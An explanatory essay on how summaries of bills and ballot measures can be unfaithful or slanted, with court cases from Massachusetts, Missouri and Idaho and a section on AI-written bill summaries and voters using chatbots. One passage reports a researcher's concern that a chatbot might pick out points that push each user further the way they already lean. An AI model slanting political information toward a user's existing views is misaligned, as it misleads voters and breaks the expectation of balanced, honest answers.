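# Neutrality and fidelity when AI models simplify contested bills and ballot measures

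## What a summary of a bill or ballot measure does, and how it can go wrong

A bill is a proposed law that a legislature has not yet passed. A ballot measure is a proposed law or constitutional amendment that voters accept or reject at an election. Legislatures send some measures to the ballot. Private citizens draft others, called initiatives, and qualify them for the ballot by collecting signatures. Bills and measures use technical language, and many amend older laws that a reader would have to look up. Most people learn about them from a short summary, increasingly one written by an AI language model. Such a summary can misstate what the law would do, and it can favour one side even when every sentence in it is true.

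### The official versions

A ballot title is the short official description of a measure that appears on the ballot; some states call the shortest version a ballot label. An official summary is a description of a bill or measure that a public body writes under a legal or institutional duty to be fair. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes the summaries for bills in the US Congress. In the states, legislative staff write bill reports and fact sheets.

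States differ in who writes a ballot title. Ballotpedia's *Ballot title*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of American politics, separates states where a public office or board decides the title from states where the measure's sponsors do. In California, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, writes the title, summary and label, as Micheli (2022) explains in *California Ballot Titles*. In New York, a state board decides the wording. In North Dakota, the secretary of state does so in consultation with the attorney general, Ballotpedia reports. In Alabama, an eighteen-member Fair Ballot Commission, which includes the governor and several academics and lawyers, writes a "ballot statement" for voters, according to the State Democracy Research Initiative's *Direct Democracy in the States*.

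In Arkansas, sponsors write the title and submit it to the attorney general for certification, a process that the Arkansas Attorney General's *Explaining the Ballot Title Review Process* traces to a 1943 law. In Oklahoma, sponsors submit a draft, and the attorney general may rewrite it if it doesn't meet the legal requirements.

Many of these officials are elected party politicians, so the choice of author is open to dispute. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1534* describes a bill that would transfer the job of writing statewide titles from the secretary of state and the attorney general to the Legislative Council, the legislature's drafting office.

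All these texts are short, partly because the law limits their length. Arizona limits a title to 50 words. The Washington State Legislature's *Ballot title and summary by attorney general* limits a summary to 75 words and gives the attorney general five working days to write both the title and the summary. Space on the ballot and voters' time are also limited. Arkansas law allows a person no more than ten minutes in the booth, and courts there have connected the length of a title to that limit.

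Several states also require plain language, meaning wording that its intended readers can understand on first reading. New York State Senator Leroy Comrie argued for such a rule by citing two proposals on the state's 2021 ballot that only a reader at college level could follow. The Oklahoma Policy Institute's *Ballot Title* explains that a title in Oklahoma can have at most 200 words, must suit an eighth-grade reader and must make clear the effect of a "yes" and a "no" vote. The South Dakota Attorney General has the same word limit for explaining a measure and identifying its "legal consequences".

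### How AI models came to write summaries

Few measures reach a ballot in any year, but there are many bills. By mid-2026, LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation, was following 204,562 items in Congress and the fifty state legislatures for the current two-year period. Not all of them have official summaries, and some of those summaries do not explain much.

BillTrack50, a competing service, says it turned to AI because of that gap. Its *AI Generated Bill Summaries* explains that, for every bill in the company's database, a model uses the title, the state's own summary and the text to produce a few lines of plain English. The model writes a new summary whenever a new version of the bill appears, and anyone can read it without an account. The company says it is "very pleased" with the accuracy but does not guarantee it, and advises users to read the full text of any bill that matters to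 them. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, offers AI summaries of bills in its State Net service, chiefly for policy professionals.

Voters have also begun to ask chatbots directly. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from October 2026, in which 8 percent said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. Among chatbot users the share was 15 percent, according to a local news outlet's report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Most of those seeking election information wanted to know candidates' positions (76 percent) or to check something they had heard (71 percent). Nobody seems to have counted how many ask about ballot measures.

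The 8 percent probably understates how many people see AI-written election information, because much of it appears without their asking for it. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15 percent said they were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates, while 62 percent expected to use Google Search, which often places an AI summary above its results. How often it does so for political searches is unknown.

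The appeal of using chatbots is easiest to see where the ballot is long. Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026) reports that Californians had 14 propositions to research that year, and its correspondent tried three chatbots on his own ballot. Voters elsewhere uploaded photographs of their ballots. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), which first ran in the New York Times, quotes one of them, Rikki Powers of Baltimore. He said that research for his previous vote had taken about 20 hours and this one had taken an hour. Academics have also built chatbots for this purpose. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested one on three California initiatives during the 2024 election.

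### Fidelity and neutrality

In the California Legislature's *SB636* (2019), the attorney general's duty is to give "a true and impartial statement of the purpose of the measure". Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, similarly wants political answers to be "accurate and balanced". In each phrase, the two adjectives mean different things.

A faithful summary says nothing false about a measure's text or legal effect, and leaves out nothing that would change a reader's understanding of either. Legal effect means whatever would change in law if the measure passed, including changes that follow from other laws linked to it. A legal error is a statement or omission that gives a wrong account of what the law would require, allow or change.

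A neutral summary does not favour a measure's supporters or opponents through its choice of content, its wording or its order. A summary that favours either side in these ways is slanted, even if every sentence in it is true.

A small invented bill shows how far apart the two can come. Tenants' groups support it and landlords' groups oppose it.

1. In any twelve-month period, a landlord may not raise a sitting tenant's rent by more than 5 percent.
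2. Section 1 does not apply to a home during the first fifteen years after its construction.
3. A landlord who knowingly violates section 1 is liable to the tenant for three times the excess rent.
4. No city or county may enforce a limit on rent increases lower than the limit in section 1.

Here is a summary that is false but even-handed:

> The bill would limit rent increases for sitting tenants to 5 percent in any twelve months. Homes would be exempt for their first ten years. A landlord who knowingly broke the limit would pay the state a fine of three times the excess rent. Cities and counties could not enforce a lower limit.

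The summary gives each section one sentence, in the bill's own order and in neutral words, but it contains two legal errors. The exemption lasts fifteen years, so a tenant in a twelve-year-old home who relied on the summary would wrongly expect the limit to apply. The money also goes to the tenant under the bill, so someone whose landlord knowingly overcharged them $100 a month for a year could claim $3,600, but the summary leaves this out. The first error overstates how much the bill helps tenants and the second understates it, so neither side has an obvious reason to be pleased.

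The next summary is true but slanted:

> The bill would protect sitting tenants from rent increases of more than 5 percent in any twelve months. Tenants whose landlords knowingly overcharged them would collect three times the excess. The protection would begin once a home was fifteen years old, and cities and counties could not enforce a lower limit.

The summary covers all four sections and is legally accurate. But "protect" is a word a supporter would choose, the payment to tenants now comes before the exemption, and the exemption reads as the date a benefit starts. An opponent could slant the summary the other way. It could open with the cities and counties the bill would overrule, then add that owners could not go above 5 percent even if their costs rose faster, which is also true because no section makes an exception for costs.

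Checking each sentence of a summary against the text would catch the mistakes in the first example and find none in the second. A reader who looks only for loaded wording would miss those mistakes and object to the second example.

### Three operations, and what each can break

To shorten a law, an official or a model has to select provisions, replace legal terms with ordinary words, and decide on the order and emphasis.

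Choosing what to leave out of a summary can damage both its fidelity and its neutrality. The invented bill is 70 words long, and an Arizona title may have no more than 50. Cutting section 4 would mislead some tenants, though it looks like the part to cut because it deals with local governments and the rest deals with rents. If a tenant pays $1,000 a month in a city that already limits increases to 3 percent, the landlord can add $30 this year, but could add $50 if the bill passed. Without section 4, the summary would leave this tenant believing that the bill adds a protection when it weakens one. The omission is a legal error, and it also slants the summary by removing the provision most likely to reduce tenants' support for the bill.

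What a summary should include also depends on who is reading. The LexisNexis summaries may set out compliance requirements, penalties and the people affected, which suits a landlord's lawyer better than a voter. In Washington, the state's budget office, rather than the summary's author, describes what a ballot measure would do to public revenue and costs, in a separate statement of at most 100 words, according to a bill report from the Washington State Legislature.

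A chatbot may select different points for different people. Rafael Batista, who researches the societal effects of AI, told NPR in *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that a chatbot might pick out points that push users further the way they already lean. He was speaking about voters' research in general, but if the same happens with ballot measures, two neighbours could get summaries of the same measure that slant in opposite directions, and neither would see the other's. Any slant in a printed ballot title is at least the same for everyone, and critics can read the title.

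Replacing legal terms mostly threatens fidelity. The false summary above changed "liable to the tenant" to "a fine", which suggests that the landlord would pay the government instead of the tenant. Smaller changes can matter as much. If a summary says "a year" instead of "any twelve-month period", a reader may think of the calendar year and conclude that a landlord could add 5 percent in December and another 5 percent in January, or 10.25 percent in all, which the bill forbids. If it drops "knowingly", a landlord who made an honest mistake appears to owe triple. The substitute can also carry a slant. "Tenant protection" and "price control" both describe section 1, but each is a term that one side favors.

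Order and emphasis seldom create a legal error by themselves, because moving a true sentence doesn't make it false. They usually create slant, as when a summary spends two sentences on the payment to tenants and half a clause on the exemption. A borderline case is a summary that states the 5 percent rule without qualification in the first line and the fifteen-year exemption in the last. It is accurate as a whole but misinforms anyone who stops reading early. In a chatbot's summary, the user's question can also affect the emphasis. David Rand, who studies AI and political persuasion at Cornell University, told reporters in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI tends to frame candidates' views from the voter's perspective.

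### Where the views part

People who agree that a summary should be faithful and neutral still disagree about how to write one. Some want the author to keep to the words of the text, because they think predictions about a law let in error and partisanship. Others want the summary to state what the measure would do. For the invented bill, an author taking the first approach would only restate section 4. One taking the second would add that tenants in the city with the 3 percent limit would lose it, even though the bill doesn't mention that city's ordinance.

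People also disagree about who should write the summaries. Some would leave it to staff who are accountable for their wording. In Washington, a critic of the attorney general's wording can challenge it in superior court, which has the final say, while a reader who distrusts a summary on BillTrack50 can click a link to report it. Others would let models write the summaries once the models have passed suitable tests, because no public office is going to produce readable summaries of 200,000 bills and update them after every amendment. On the related question of voters who use chatbots, Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the same reporters that it matters what those voters would do otherwise, and that few of them would spend hours in the county clerk's office.

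## The view that a summary should keep to the words of the text

In 2022, Massachusetts voters were to decide whether to add a 4 percent tax on a person's income above $1 million. The proposed constitutional amendment reserved the revenue for education and transportation, "subject to appropriation" by the legislature, and the attorney general repeated that condition in the summary for voters. Opponents of the tax sued because they wanted the summary to make clear that the legislature could spend the new money on schools and roads while moving the same amount of existing money to other uses. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court refused in *Anderson v. Attorney General* (2022), holding that a summary "need only describe the amendment itself".

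That sums up the view that an author should report what a measure contains and leave its consequences to others. Four years later, in *Lewis Finfer & others vs. Attorney General & others* (2026), the same court, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, took a tax cut off the ballot because of its summary. The case is a hard test for the view because the wording at fault came almost directly from the tax code.

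### Why an author might refuse to predict

Terms in a statute often have a legal definition, and officials and judges may have spent years applying it. Anyone can check a summary that repeats those terms against the text. An author who states an effect has to read the measure together with other laws, and sometimes guess what legislators will do. In its *Amicus Curiae Brief of National Federation of Independent Business* (2026), the NFIB Legal Center argued that the attorney general has no duty to find and include a legal effect that the measure doesn't expressly state. The center is the legal arm of a small-business association that supported the tax cut.

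Supporters also want the ballot to mention a measure's welcome effects, and opponents its unwelcome ones, so an official who chooses among them can look partisan even when every prediction is sound. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in its *Brief of the Defendants-Appellees* (2022), described the challenge to the millionaires' tax summary as an attempt to "sway the outcome of that vote" through speculation. The NFIB Legal Center warned that a duty to report consequences would turn the attorney general into a "devil's advocate" who searches every initiative for side effects.

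The litigants supply some evidence for this worry. James Stergios, Christopher Carlozzi and Paul Craney were among the people who sued in 2022 because the summary of a tax increase left out a possible consequence. In 2026 the same three names appeared among the interveners (outsiders whom a court allows to join a case) who defended the summary of a tax cut and argued that it didn't have to cover every consequence. Kevin Martin was the lawyer both times. This suggests that support for including consequences in a summary depends on which consequences they are, though it doesn't prove bad faith, because the two cases differ in law.

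It is also hard to decide where a list of effects should stop. Young reported in *Top judges find fault with AG Campbell’s tax cut ballot question summary* that the governor's budget office found two more effects of the tax cut just before the court heard the case. The cut would end a state tax deduction for charitable gifts, because the legislature had made the deduction available only in years when the income tax rate is 5 percent. Losing the deduction would cost taxpayers about $480 million by fiscal year 2031. The cut would also raise the rate on larger S corporations, a type of company whose profits pass through to its owners' tax returns, from 3 to 4 percent. Neither effect had been widely discussed. The attorney general had finished the summary eight months earlier, so a strict duty to state every effect would have made it defective for reasons that apparently nobody had noticed. Martin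 told the justices that if a summary had to cover every cross-reference, "this is no longer a concise summary".

When Massachusetts voters gained the power to pass laws directly in 1918, the state constitution required the attorney general to write a "description" of each measure. Judges took that word to require a great deal of detail, and the descriptions were long and cumbersome. A 1944 amendment required "a fair, concise summary" instead.

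### What "fair" and "concise" require

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court gave the main interpretation of those words in *Sears v. Treasurer & Receiver General* (1951). In November 1950, voters had approved a measure that completely rewrote the state's law on assistance for the elderly. It filled nearly eight pages of small print. The attorney general had summarized it in one sentence, which gave the minimum monthly payments ($75, or $85 for blind people) and limited them to "deserving aged persons" of 63 or over who needed support.

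That sentence left out the program's funding, which the measure earmarked from taxes on meals and fees from racing and liquor licenses. It also left out who would run the program and what medical care recipients would get. A majority had voted for the law, but the court struck it down about four weeks before it was due to take effect.

The justices in *Sears* set two conditions for a fair summary. It must not be "partisan, colored, argumentative, or in any way one sided", so it must be neutral. It must also give the voter "a fair and intelligent conception of the main outlines of the measure", which is part of what fidelity requires. An author may drop details or cover them with a general phrase, but has to mention the main features. Every omission the court listed concerned something in the measure's text, so an author can accept *Sears* in full and still leave out the measure's effects.

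Later decisions loosened the standard. Judges defer to the attorney general on what they call matters of degree, and errors invalidate a summary only if they are "significantly misleading" and likely to influence voters.

### The tax cut and its summary

Massachusetts law sorts personal income into three categories. Part A covers interest, dividends and short-term capital gains, which are profits on assets held for a year or less. Part C covers long-term capital gains, from assets held for longer. Part B covers everything else, such as wages and salaries.

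The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 4*, part of the tax code, gives the rates. Subsection (b) sets the rate for Part B income, which has been 5 percent since 2020. Subsection (c) taxes Part C income "at the same rate as provided for in paragraph (b)", with an exception for some investments in small companies.

In August 2025, ten voters filed a petition to rewrite subsection (b). The Part B rate would fall to 4.67 percent in 2027, 4.33 percent in 2028 and 4 percent from 2029. The petition didn't change subsection (c), but the new rate in (b) would also apply automatically to most long-term gains.

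The petition did spell out the same cut for interest and dividends, even though existing law already tied their rate to subsection (b) as well. The drafters therefore wrote out one linked change and left the other to take effect automatically. Someone who read only the petition would learn that the tax on dividends would fall but nothing about the tax on selling shares.

For a taxable long-term gain of $100,000, the tax would drop from $5,000 to $4,670 in 2027, $4,330 in 2028 and $4,000 from 2029. The table compares this with the tax on other kinds of income. It excludes deductions, the small-company exception (a 3 percent rate) and the surtax on income above $1 million, which adds four percentage points both before and after the change.

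| $100,000 of taxable income | Tax at current rates | Tax from 2029 under the petition | What a voter would gather from the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages (Part B) | $5,000 | $4,000 | The rate falls |
| Interest and dividends (Part A) | $5,000 | $4,000 | The rate falls |
| Long-term capital gains (Part C) | $5,000 | $4,000 | No change |
| Short-term capital gains (Part A) | $8,500 | $8,500 | No change |

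Attorney General Andrea Campbell certified the petition on September 3, 2025, and supplied the summary. According to the summary's first sentence, the law would lower the tax rates on interest and dividends and on "personal taxable income other than interest, dividends or capital gain income", with wages and salaries as examples. Young reported that Grace Gohlke, who argued the case for Campbell's office, told the court that the office had wanted to spare voters jargon like "Part B income".

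The signature forms carried this summary but not the petition's text, and more than 85,000 people had signed by early December. In January 2026, eight voters, led by the community organizer Lew Finfer, sued. *Lawsuit seeks to derail major tax cut ballot question* (2026), from the Boston public broadcaster GBH, describes two complaints. The first was that the summary failed to make clear that the cut would apply to long-term capital gains. The second, which decided the case, was that the summary wrongly said the petition excluded them.

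### The defence and the court's answer

Campbell's lawyers argued that the petition would not amend subsection (c), and that nothing in the summary contradicted this. They said the summary at most left out an "ancillary follow-on effect", and that under *Anderson* it only had to describe the measure itself.

The NFIB Legal Center added that Campbell's disputed phrase expressed the tax code's definition of Part B as income outside Parts A and C. Its position also had support from a 1941 decision, in which the justices allowed a description containing the phrase "other than domestic servants or farm laborers", although the proposed law didn't exclude those workers absolutely. They reasoned that a "slight deviation from technical exactness" should not deprive petitioners of their rights. The justices didn't discuss that passage in *Finfer*.

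The interveners made the cleverer argument that a voter would read the phrase as a label for a category of income rather than a list of what the cut excludes. The phrase puts interest, dividends and capital gains together after the words "other than". If it meant that the petition left capital gains alone, it would have to mean the same for interest and dividends, but the first half of the sentence describes a cut for those.

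That works for someone who treats the sentence as a logic puzzle, but an ordinary reader sees interest and dividends listed among the cuts and capital gains mentioned only after "other than". The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court agreed with the ordinary reader. In everyday English "other than" means "except for", so a reasonable voter would conclude that the capital gains rate would not change, which was false for most long-term gains.

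The interveners also argued that the legislature might separate the two rates before the election. The justices replied that they judge a summary against the law as it stands, since otherwise speculation about future laws could excuse any mistake. *Anderson* doesn't help the defence on this point, because whether the millionaires' tax would increase school spending depended on what legislators later chose to do, whereas the lower rate on long-term gains would follow from a law already in force.

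Voters also could not easily have corrected the mistake from other sources. Neither the petition nor the official one-sentence explanations of a "yes" and a "no" vote mention capital gains. Campaigners could have raised the issue, but the justices thought campaign material was unlikely to correct an error in a summary that voters expect to be neutral.

The court's finding that the error was likely to influence voters is the weakest part of its reasoning. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *Massachusetts High Court Keeps Income Tax Rate Reduction Initiative Off 2026 Ballot* that the court asked for no factual evidence of this. The court relied on the size of the category and on the interveners' concession that capital gains matter to "many people selling a home" as well as to the very wealthy.

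Polling offers only indirect support. GBH reported that 66 percent of respondents supported the tax cut. It also reported another survey in which support fell from 66 to 40 percent after people heard about the lost state revenue and the larger benefit to wealthier residents. That survey combined the two arguments and, as reported, did not test the capital gains point separately. It is also unclear which side the error favoured. Hiding a tax cut for investors probably helps the measure among voters who would resent one, but it also conceals a benefit from people about to sell a house.

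### Off the ballot

Campbell conceded that if the summary was unfair, the question could not go to voters. The interveners asked the court to let her correct it. The justices refused, because the constitution provides for amending a petition but not a summary once people have signed. A new summary would also have cast doubt on 85,000 signatures from people who had seen the old one. Judges elsewhere have more discretion, and in Missouri they have sent ballot language back for rewriting.

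The penalty fell on people who had not made the mistake. Stergios, who runs the Pioneer Institute, a group behind the petition, told GBH that the error was "entirely outside the control of voters and petition signers". Days later the court also removed a rent control question. The title of an interview with Campbell, *‘We made a mistake’* (Reilly, 2026), quotes an admission of error.

State legislator Sweezey has since proposed ways to catch such errors sooner and to correct them. *Amendment #11 to S2916* would have the attorney general publish each summary within five business days of sending it to the secretary of state and would create a process for challenging it. *Amendment #10 to S2916* would have a commission recommend how to replace a defective summary after people have signed. The issue may return soon, since NewBostonPost's *Massachusetts 2028 Ballot Proposals Include Income Tax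 Cut, Gas Tax Repeal* (2026) lists an income tax cut among the proposals for the next statewide ballot.

### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

Six days before *Finfer*, the same seven justices had upheld a summary that left out much more. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Caroline Pineau & others vs. Attorney General & another* (2026) concerned a petition to end the legal sale of recreational marijuana by repealing the whole chapter of law that governs it. That chapter also establishes a fund and a program for entrepreneurs from communities that marijuana enforcement had harmed, requires marijuana businesses to make agreements with their host towns, and bans open containers of marijuana in cars. Campbell's summary mentioned none of these provisions. The court held that a general phrase about repealing the laws that "legalize, regulate, and tax" retail sales was enough,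 because the constitution requires a summary of the proposed law, not of the law it would replace.

Together, the cases let an attorney general leave out side effects as long as voters still learn the main outlines of the measure. If she does mention a side effect, she has to describe it correctly. According to Young, Justice Gabrielle Wolohojian asked Gohlke at the hearing, "Once you take that on, don't you have to do it correctly?" She was referring to the words "capital gains", which were not in the petition and which the attorney general had introduced.

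A summary can survive a court challenge even if it contains a false statement. In a 1981 case, the justices found a clear error in a summary but excused it, partly because the error had only local effect and partly because the measure's text gave the correct information. In *Finfer*, by contrast, the error concerned a statewide tax and the text did not help voters.

The distinction between omissions and false statements is convenient for judges, who can check a false statement against the law but must rank a long list of possible effects to decide whether an omission matters. The difference matters less to voters. Fidelity rules out any omission that would change a reader's understanding, and the marijuana summary is harder to defend by that standard than it was in court. Someone who wanted stricter marijuana laws could read the whole summary without learning that the state's open-container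 ban would also end, though driving under the influence would remain illegal. The rule also gives cautious officials a reason to write less, because leaving out a side effect is much safer than trying to explain it.

### Statutory categories in ordinary English

Campbell's phrase correctly defined Part B income, but its placement in the summary made it false. The tax code uses the definition to sort each dollar into one of three categories. The rates come two sections later, where the reader also finds that categories share a rate. In the summary, the definition follows the words "lower the tax rates on", so it reads as a list of who will not get the tax cut.

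Someone who favours keeping to the text can fairly object that Campbell departed from it. Even the NFIB Legal Center acknowledged that her explanation of Part B was the only part of the disputed passage that strayed from the petition's wording. If she had written "Part B taxable income", the sentence would have been true, but few voters would have understood it, and earlier Massachusetts decisions call for "plain English that a reasonable voter can readily comprehend". An AI model told to remove jargon could easily make the same substitution, and an automated check against the petition alone could miss the error because the petition doesn't mention capital gains.

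The official explanation of a "yes" vote used the phrase "other personal taxable income such as wages and salaries", which isn't false because it states no exclusion. But a homeowner about to sell would still not learn from it that the tax on the sale could fall. One more sentence in the summary would have told them: "Under current law, the rate on most long-term capital gains would fall as well." An author who added it would have to explain why capital gains deserved a sentence and the charitable deduction did not. That requires judging which effects matter most to voters, which keeping to the text is meant to avoid.

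## The view that a summary should say what the measure would do

In November 2024, Missouri voters added a right to abortion to the state constitution. The next year, the legislature proposed an amendment to repeal that right and ban most abortions. Legislators wrote the ballot summary themselves and left out the repeal, according to *Missouri courts keep rewriting 'unfair' ballot language*, a report from the Kansas City public radio station KCUR.

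A voter chooses between the law after a "yes" and the law after a "no", and so needs to know how they differ. A list of provisions describes only the law after a "yes". One provision of the Missouri amendment would allow abortion after rape or incest before twelve weeks of pregnancy. Someone who doesn't know that the constitution already protects abortion until viability (roughly, the point when a fetus could survive outside the womb) could think this is a new freedom. A summary could describe every provision correctly and still leave the reader unsure whether the amendment expands or restricts access to abortion.

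Daniel Green, a Republican trial judge, rejected the legislature's summary and then a replacement by Denny Hoskins, the secretary of state. Green approved a later version in October 2025, and the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Hanaway Wins Key Court Ruling* (2025) called the decision "a sweeping victory for the people of Missouri". Two months later, the Missouri Court of Appeals replaced that version too in *Fitz-James v. Hoskins* (2025). Judge Janet Sutton's reason, quoted in KSMU's *Missouri ballot measure to overturn abortion rights gets a rewrite* (2025), was that the official wording failed to "sufficiently advise voters" of the repeal.

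The judges' version still lists provisions, but it opens with "Repeal the 2024 voter-approved Amendment providing reproductive healthcare rights" and explains that those rights include abortion until viability. The exceptions for rape, incest, emergencies and fetal anomalies come second (Missouri Catholic Conference, *Missouri Appeals Court Rewrites Amendment 3 Ballot Language*, 2025). Someone who thinks a summary should keep to the text could fairly reply that the repeal was part of the proposal, so a careful list would have included it. That reply is harder to make in Missouri's next case.

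### A tax measure described by its tax cuts

Missouri's constitution bars sales taxes on anything that was not subject to them on January 1, 2015. The ban protects haircuts, livestock feed, medical supplies and many other things. Amendment 5, which the governor placed on the August 2026 ballot, would order the legislature to phase out the state income tax as revenue grows. It would also let legislators extend the sales tax to any goods and services.

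The legislature again wrote the summary. Jill Owens, who opposed the amendment, and a committee that supported it both sued over the summary. The trial judge found the summary fair, but the Missouri Court of Appeals rewrote it in *Owens v. Hoskins* (2026).

| Subject | The legislature's wording | The judges' wording |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | "Phase-out the individual income tax based on revenue growth" | "Require legislative phase-out" of the tax, also based on revenue growth |
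| Sales tax | "Modify the sales and use tax to eliminate income tax and reduce local taxes" | "authorize the expansion of sales and use taxes" |
| Limits on taxation | Nothing | "Curtail constitutional limits on taxing goods and services" |
| Local taxes | "Reduce personal property and other local taxes when local revenues increase" | "Require local tax rate cuts" if local sales tax revenue increases |
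| Schools | "Protect local funding for public schools and other purposes" | The local cuts must come "without reducing school funding" |

The legislature did mention the sales tax, and "modify" covers an expansion, as a general phrase covered the open-container ban in the Massachusetts marijuana case, where the justices were satisfied. But the first three lines of the legislature's summary are all about a tax cut and don't mention where the money would come from. The state's lawyer admitted at the hearing that expanding sales tax revenue was "certainly the plan". The judges held that voters shouldn't read about the end of the income tax without learning how the legislature meant to pay for it.

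They also corrected some legal errors. The amendment wouldn't cut any tax by itself, since the legislature would have to pass further laws. Local governments would have to lower one or more of several tax rates, only some of them on property, so a homeowner's property tax might not fall. The supporters also won some changes, including the opening word "Require", because they wanted voters to know that the phase-out was mandatory.

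Owens and the supporters both objected to the words "and other purposes", which seemed to mean that unnamed local programs would be protected. The judges thought the sentence structure had created this meaning by accident, and they cut the phrase.

The judges' summary is incomplete too, because it leaves out an offset that Amendment 5 requires. Any law that expanded the sales tax to replace the income tax would also have to cut the top income tax rate by enough to give up about the same revenue. The judges also removed the offset from the longer explanation for polling places, where Hoskins had included it. A supporter could reasonably call these omissions slanted. Missouri limits a summary to fifty words, not counting articles such as "the", and the judges used exactly fifty.

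Legislators' summary of Amendment 4, which would make it harder for citizens to amend the constitution by initiative, emphasized foreign campaign spending, petition fraud and public hearings. Green ordered those provisions removed from the summary because they largely repeated current law and, as KCUR reports, didn't show what the measure would do. A provision that changes nothing can take up space in a summary and make a measure look more attractive, but an author who only compares the summary with the measure's text has no reason to remove it.

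### Where a list of effects should stop

Missouri judges allow a summary to describe a measure's "legal and probable effects". That limit mattered in a case about an initiative to add 23 words to the state constitution. The initiative would make education a "fundamental right" and require the state to provide high-quality free public schools. Hoskins wrote that the initiative would "potentially eliminate existing state scholarship programs" for students with disabilities and from low-income families.

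Judge Christopher Limbaugh rejected this, according to KCUR's *Judge orders Missouri Secretary of State to rewrite summary*. He reasoned that the word "potentially" showed the problem, because an effect that is merely possible isn't probable. The scholarships would end only if someone sued and won, and he said the court couldn't "predetermine the result of that future litigation". He also struck a line saying the state could no longer support alternatives to free public schools.

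The effects of Amendment 5 also depend on future decisions, since legislators might never tax haircuts. But they would gain the power to do so as soon as the amendment took effect, and "authorize" describes that power without predicting how they would use it. A summary writer can often avoid a forecast this way. In the education case, Hoskins could have written that the initiative would create a new constitutional right and left out what judges might do with it.

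The test restricts a summary to legal effects, but an author still has to decide which of them are central. In *Finfer*, the capital gains cut and the loss of the charitable deduction would both pass as legal effects. The Missouri Court of Appeals judges acknowledged that fifty words aren't always enough to cover even the central effects.

Stating a measure's effects also creates more chances for legal error. In his summary of another initiative, which would keep public money out of private schools, Hoskins wrote that it would end programs giving direct aid to students with special education needs. The petition contained an exception for disability-related services, and the appeals court found the summary misleading. Copying the petition's provisions would have been safer.

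### Deference to elected officials

Missouri's Republican officials say the judges are imposing their own emphasis. Governor Mike Kehoe complained that "three unelected judges decided to mislead Missouri voters" about Amendment 5. Attorney General Catherine Hanaway said the appeals court had changed every ballot title it considered over the past year, despite a duty to defer to elected officials. In her view, legislators may emphasize what they think is most important, because "that's what the people of Missouri elected their representatives to do".

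KCUR counted five measures on which courts had rejected or rewritten Hoskins's wording in his first year and a half, and three on which they had rewritten the legislature's. The count includes only summaries that someone challenged in court, so it is weak evidence about official summaries in general. Two of the trial judges who ruled against the officials, Green and Limbaugh, are Republicans, which makes it less likely that the rulings reflect hostile judges rather than bad summaries. In one case, Hoskins had described the state's congressional map as a "gerrymandered" plan that "protects incumbent politicians", and his own lawyers admitted that this was argumentative.

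Hanaway's claim about emphasis is hard to reconcile with Missouri law, which requires a "true and impartial statement" of a measure's purposes. Legislators who have just voted for a proposal are not impartial about it, and winning an election doesn't make them so. The narrower argument for deference is better. Somebody has to choose which effects to include when a summary can't fit them all, and judges working against a printing deadline may choose badly, as the missing offset in Amendment 5 suggests.

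Judges can enforce accuracy without writing the summary themselves. Idaho's supreme court normally identifies the defect and sends the wording back to the officials. This respects the officials' role, but it is slower than having the court rewrite the summary, and it gives them another chance to slant it. Derek Clinger of the State Democracy Research Initiative told KCUR that officials who push aggressive wording have little to lose, since a court reversal is usually the only consequence.

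In November 2024, Ohio voters considered an amendment intended to curb gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to benefit a party. Officials wrote on the ballot that it would "require gerrymandering". The state's highest court left most of their wording in place, KCUR reports, so they kept a loaded word that Missouri's officials later had to give up. Voters rejected the amendment, though this doesn't show that the wording defeated it.

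### An initiative of 1,226 words in a title of 20

Idaho's attorney general must write a short title of no more than twenty words for each initiative. In 2025 Raúl Labrador, a Republican, had to write one for a 1,226-word abortion-rights initiative. He mentioned a right to abortion "up to fetus viability" and a right to make reproductive decisions.

In *Idahoans United for Women and Families v. Labrador*, Zahn (2025) wrote for a unanimous court that this was not enough. The court replaced the opinion with a substitute eight days later (Idaho Supreme Court, *Idahoans United for Women and Families v. Labrador*, 2025). Labrador had argued that the initiative had at least ten key features, too many for a short title, while the sponsors counted three. The justices settled on four. Labrador had covered two of them, abortion before viability and a right to privacy in reproductive decisions, but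 not abortion after viability to protect the patient's health or legal protection for healthcare providers.

The two sides and the court disagreed about how many main effects the measure had, even before considering how to word them. Zahn gave a practical reason for requiring all four. Doctors might care most about their own liability, and other voters about abortion after viability, so an official who picks the "most important" change also picks which readers to inform.

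Labrador pointed to a 1993 decision in which the court accepted a much vaguer title, "An act establishing state policies regarding homosexuality", for an initiative that would have restricted gay people's rights in four ways. Zahn considered that case different because a general phrase can cover everything, whereas a title that names two changes suggests there are only two. That makes sense as a rule about completeness, but it is a poor rule for anyone who thinks voters need to know a measure's effects, because the 1993 title didn't show whether the initiative would expand rights or restrict them.

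The Idaho Secretary of State's *Change to Short Ballot Title and Fiscal Impact Statement* shows that the new title fits all four features into exactly twenty words. The result reads like a set of notes, ending in "right to privacy; healthcare provider liability protections". The Idaho Attorney General pointed out that the sponsors' proposed title had also missed key features.

The initiative reached the 2026 ballot as Proposition One, and the parties went back to court over separate statements explaining a "yes" and a "no" vote. The sponsors wanted the statements to say only that Proposition One would become law or that abortion law would stay the same. State officials instead described the laws. For a "no" vote, they wrote that current law allowed abortion when necessary to "protect the life of the mother" and in "reported cases of rape or incest".

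In *Idahoans United for Women and Families v. McGrane*, Moeller (2026) explained why this was wrong. Idaho allows an abortion when it is necessary to "prevent the death" of the woman, which is narrower than protecting her life. The exception for rape and incest ends after the first trimester and requires documentation. Moeller held that officials could leave out the substance, but had to describe it correctly if they included it. The Massachusetts justices had reached much the same position in *Finfer*.

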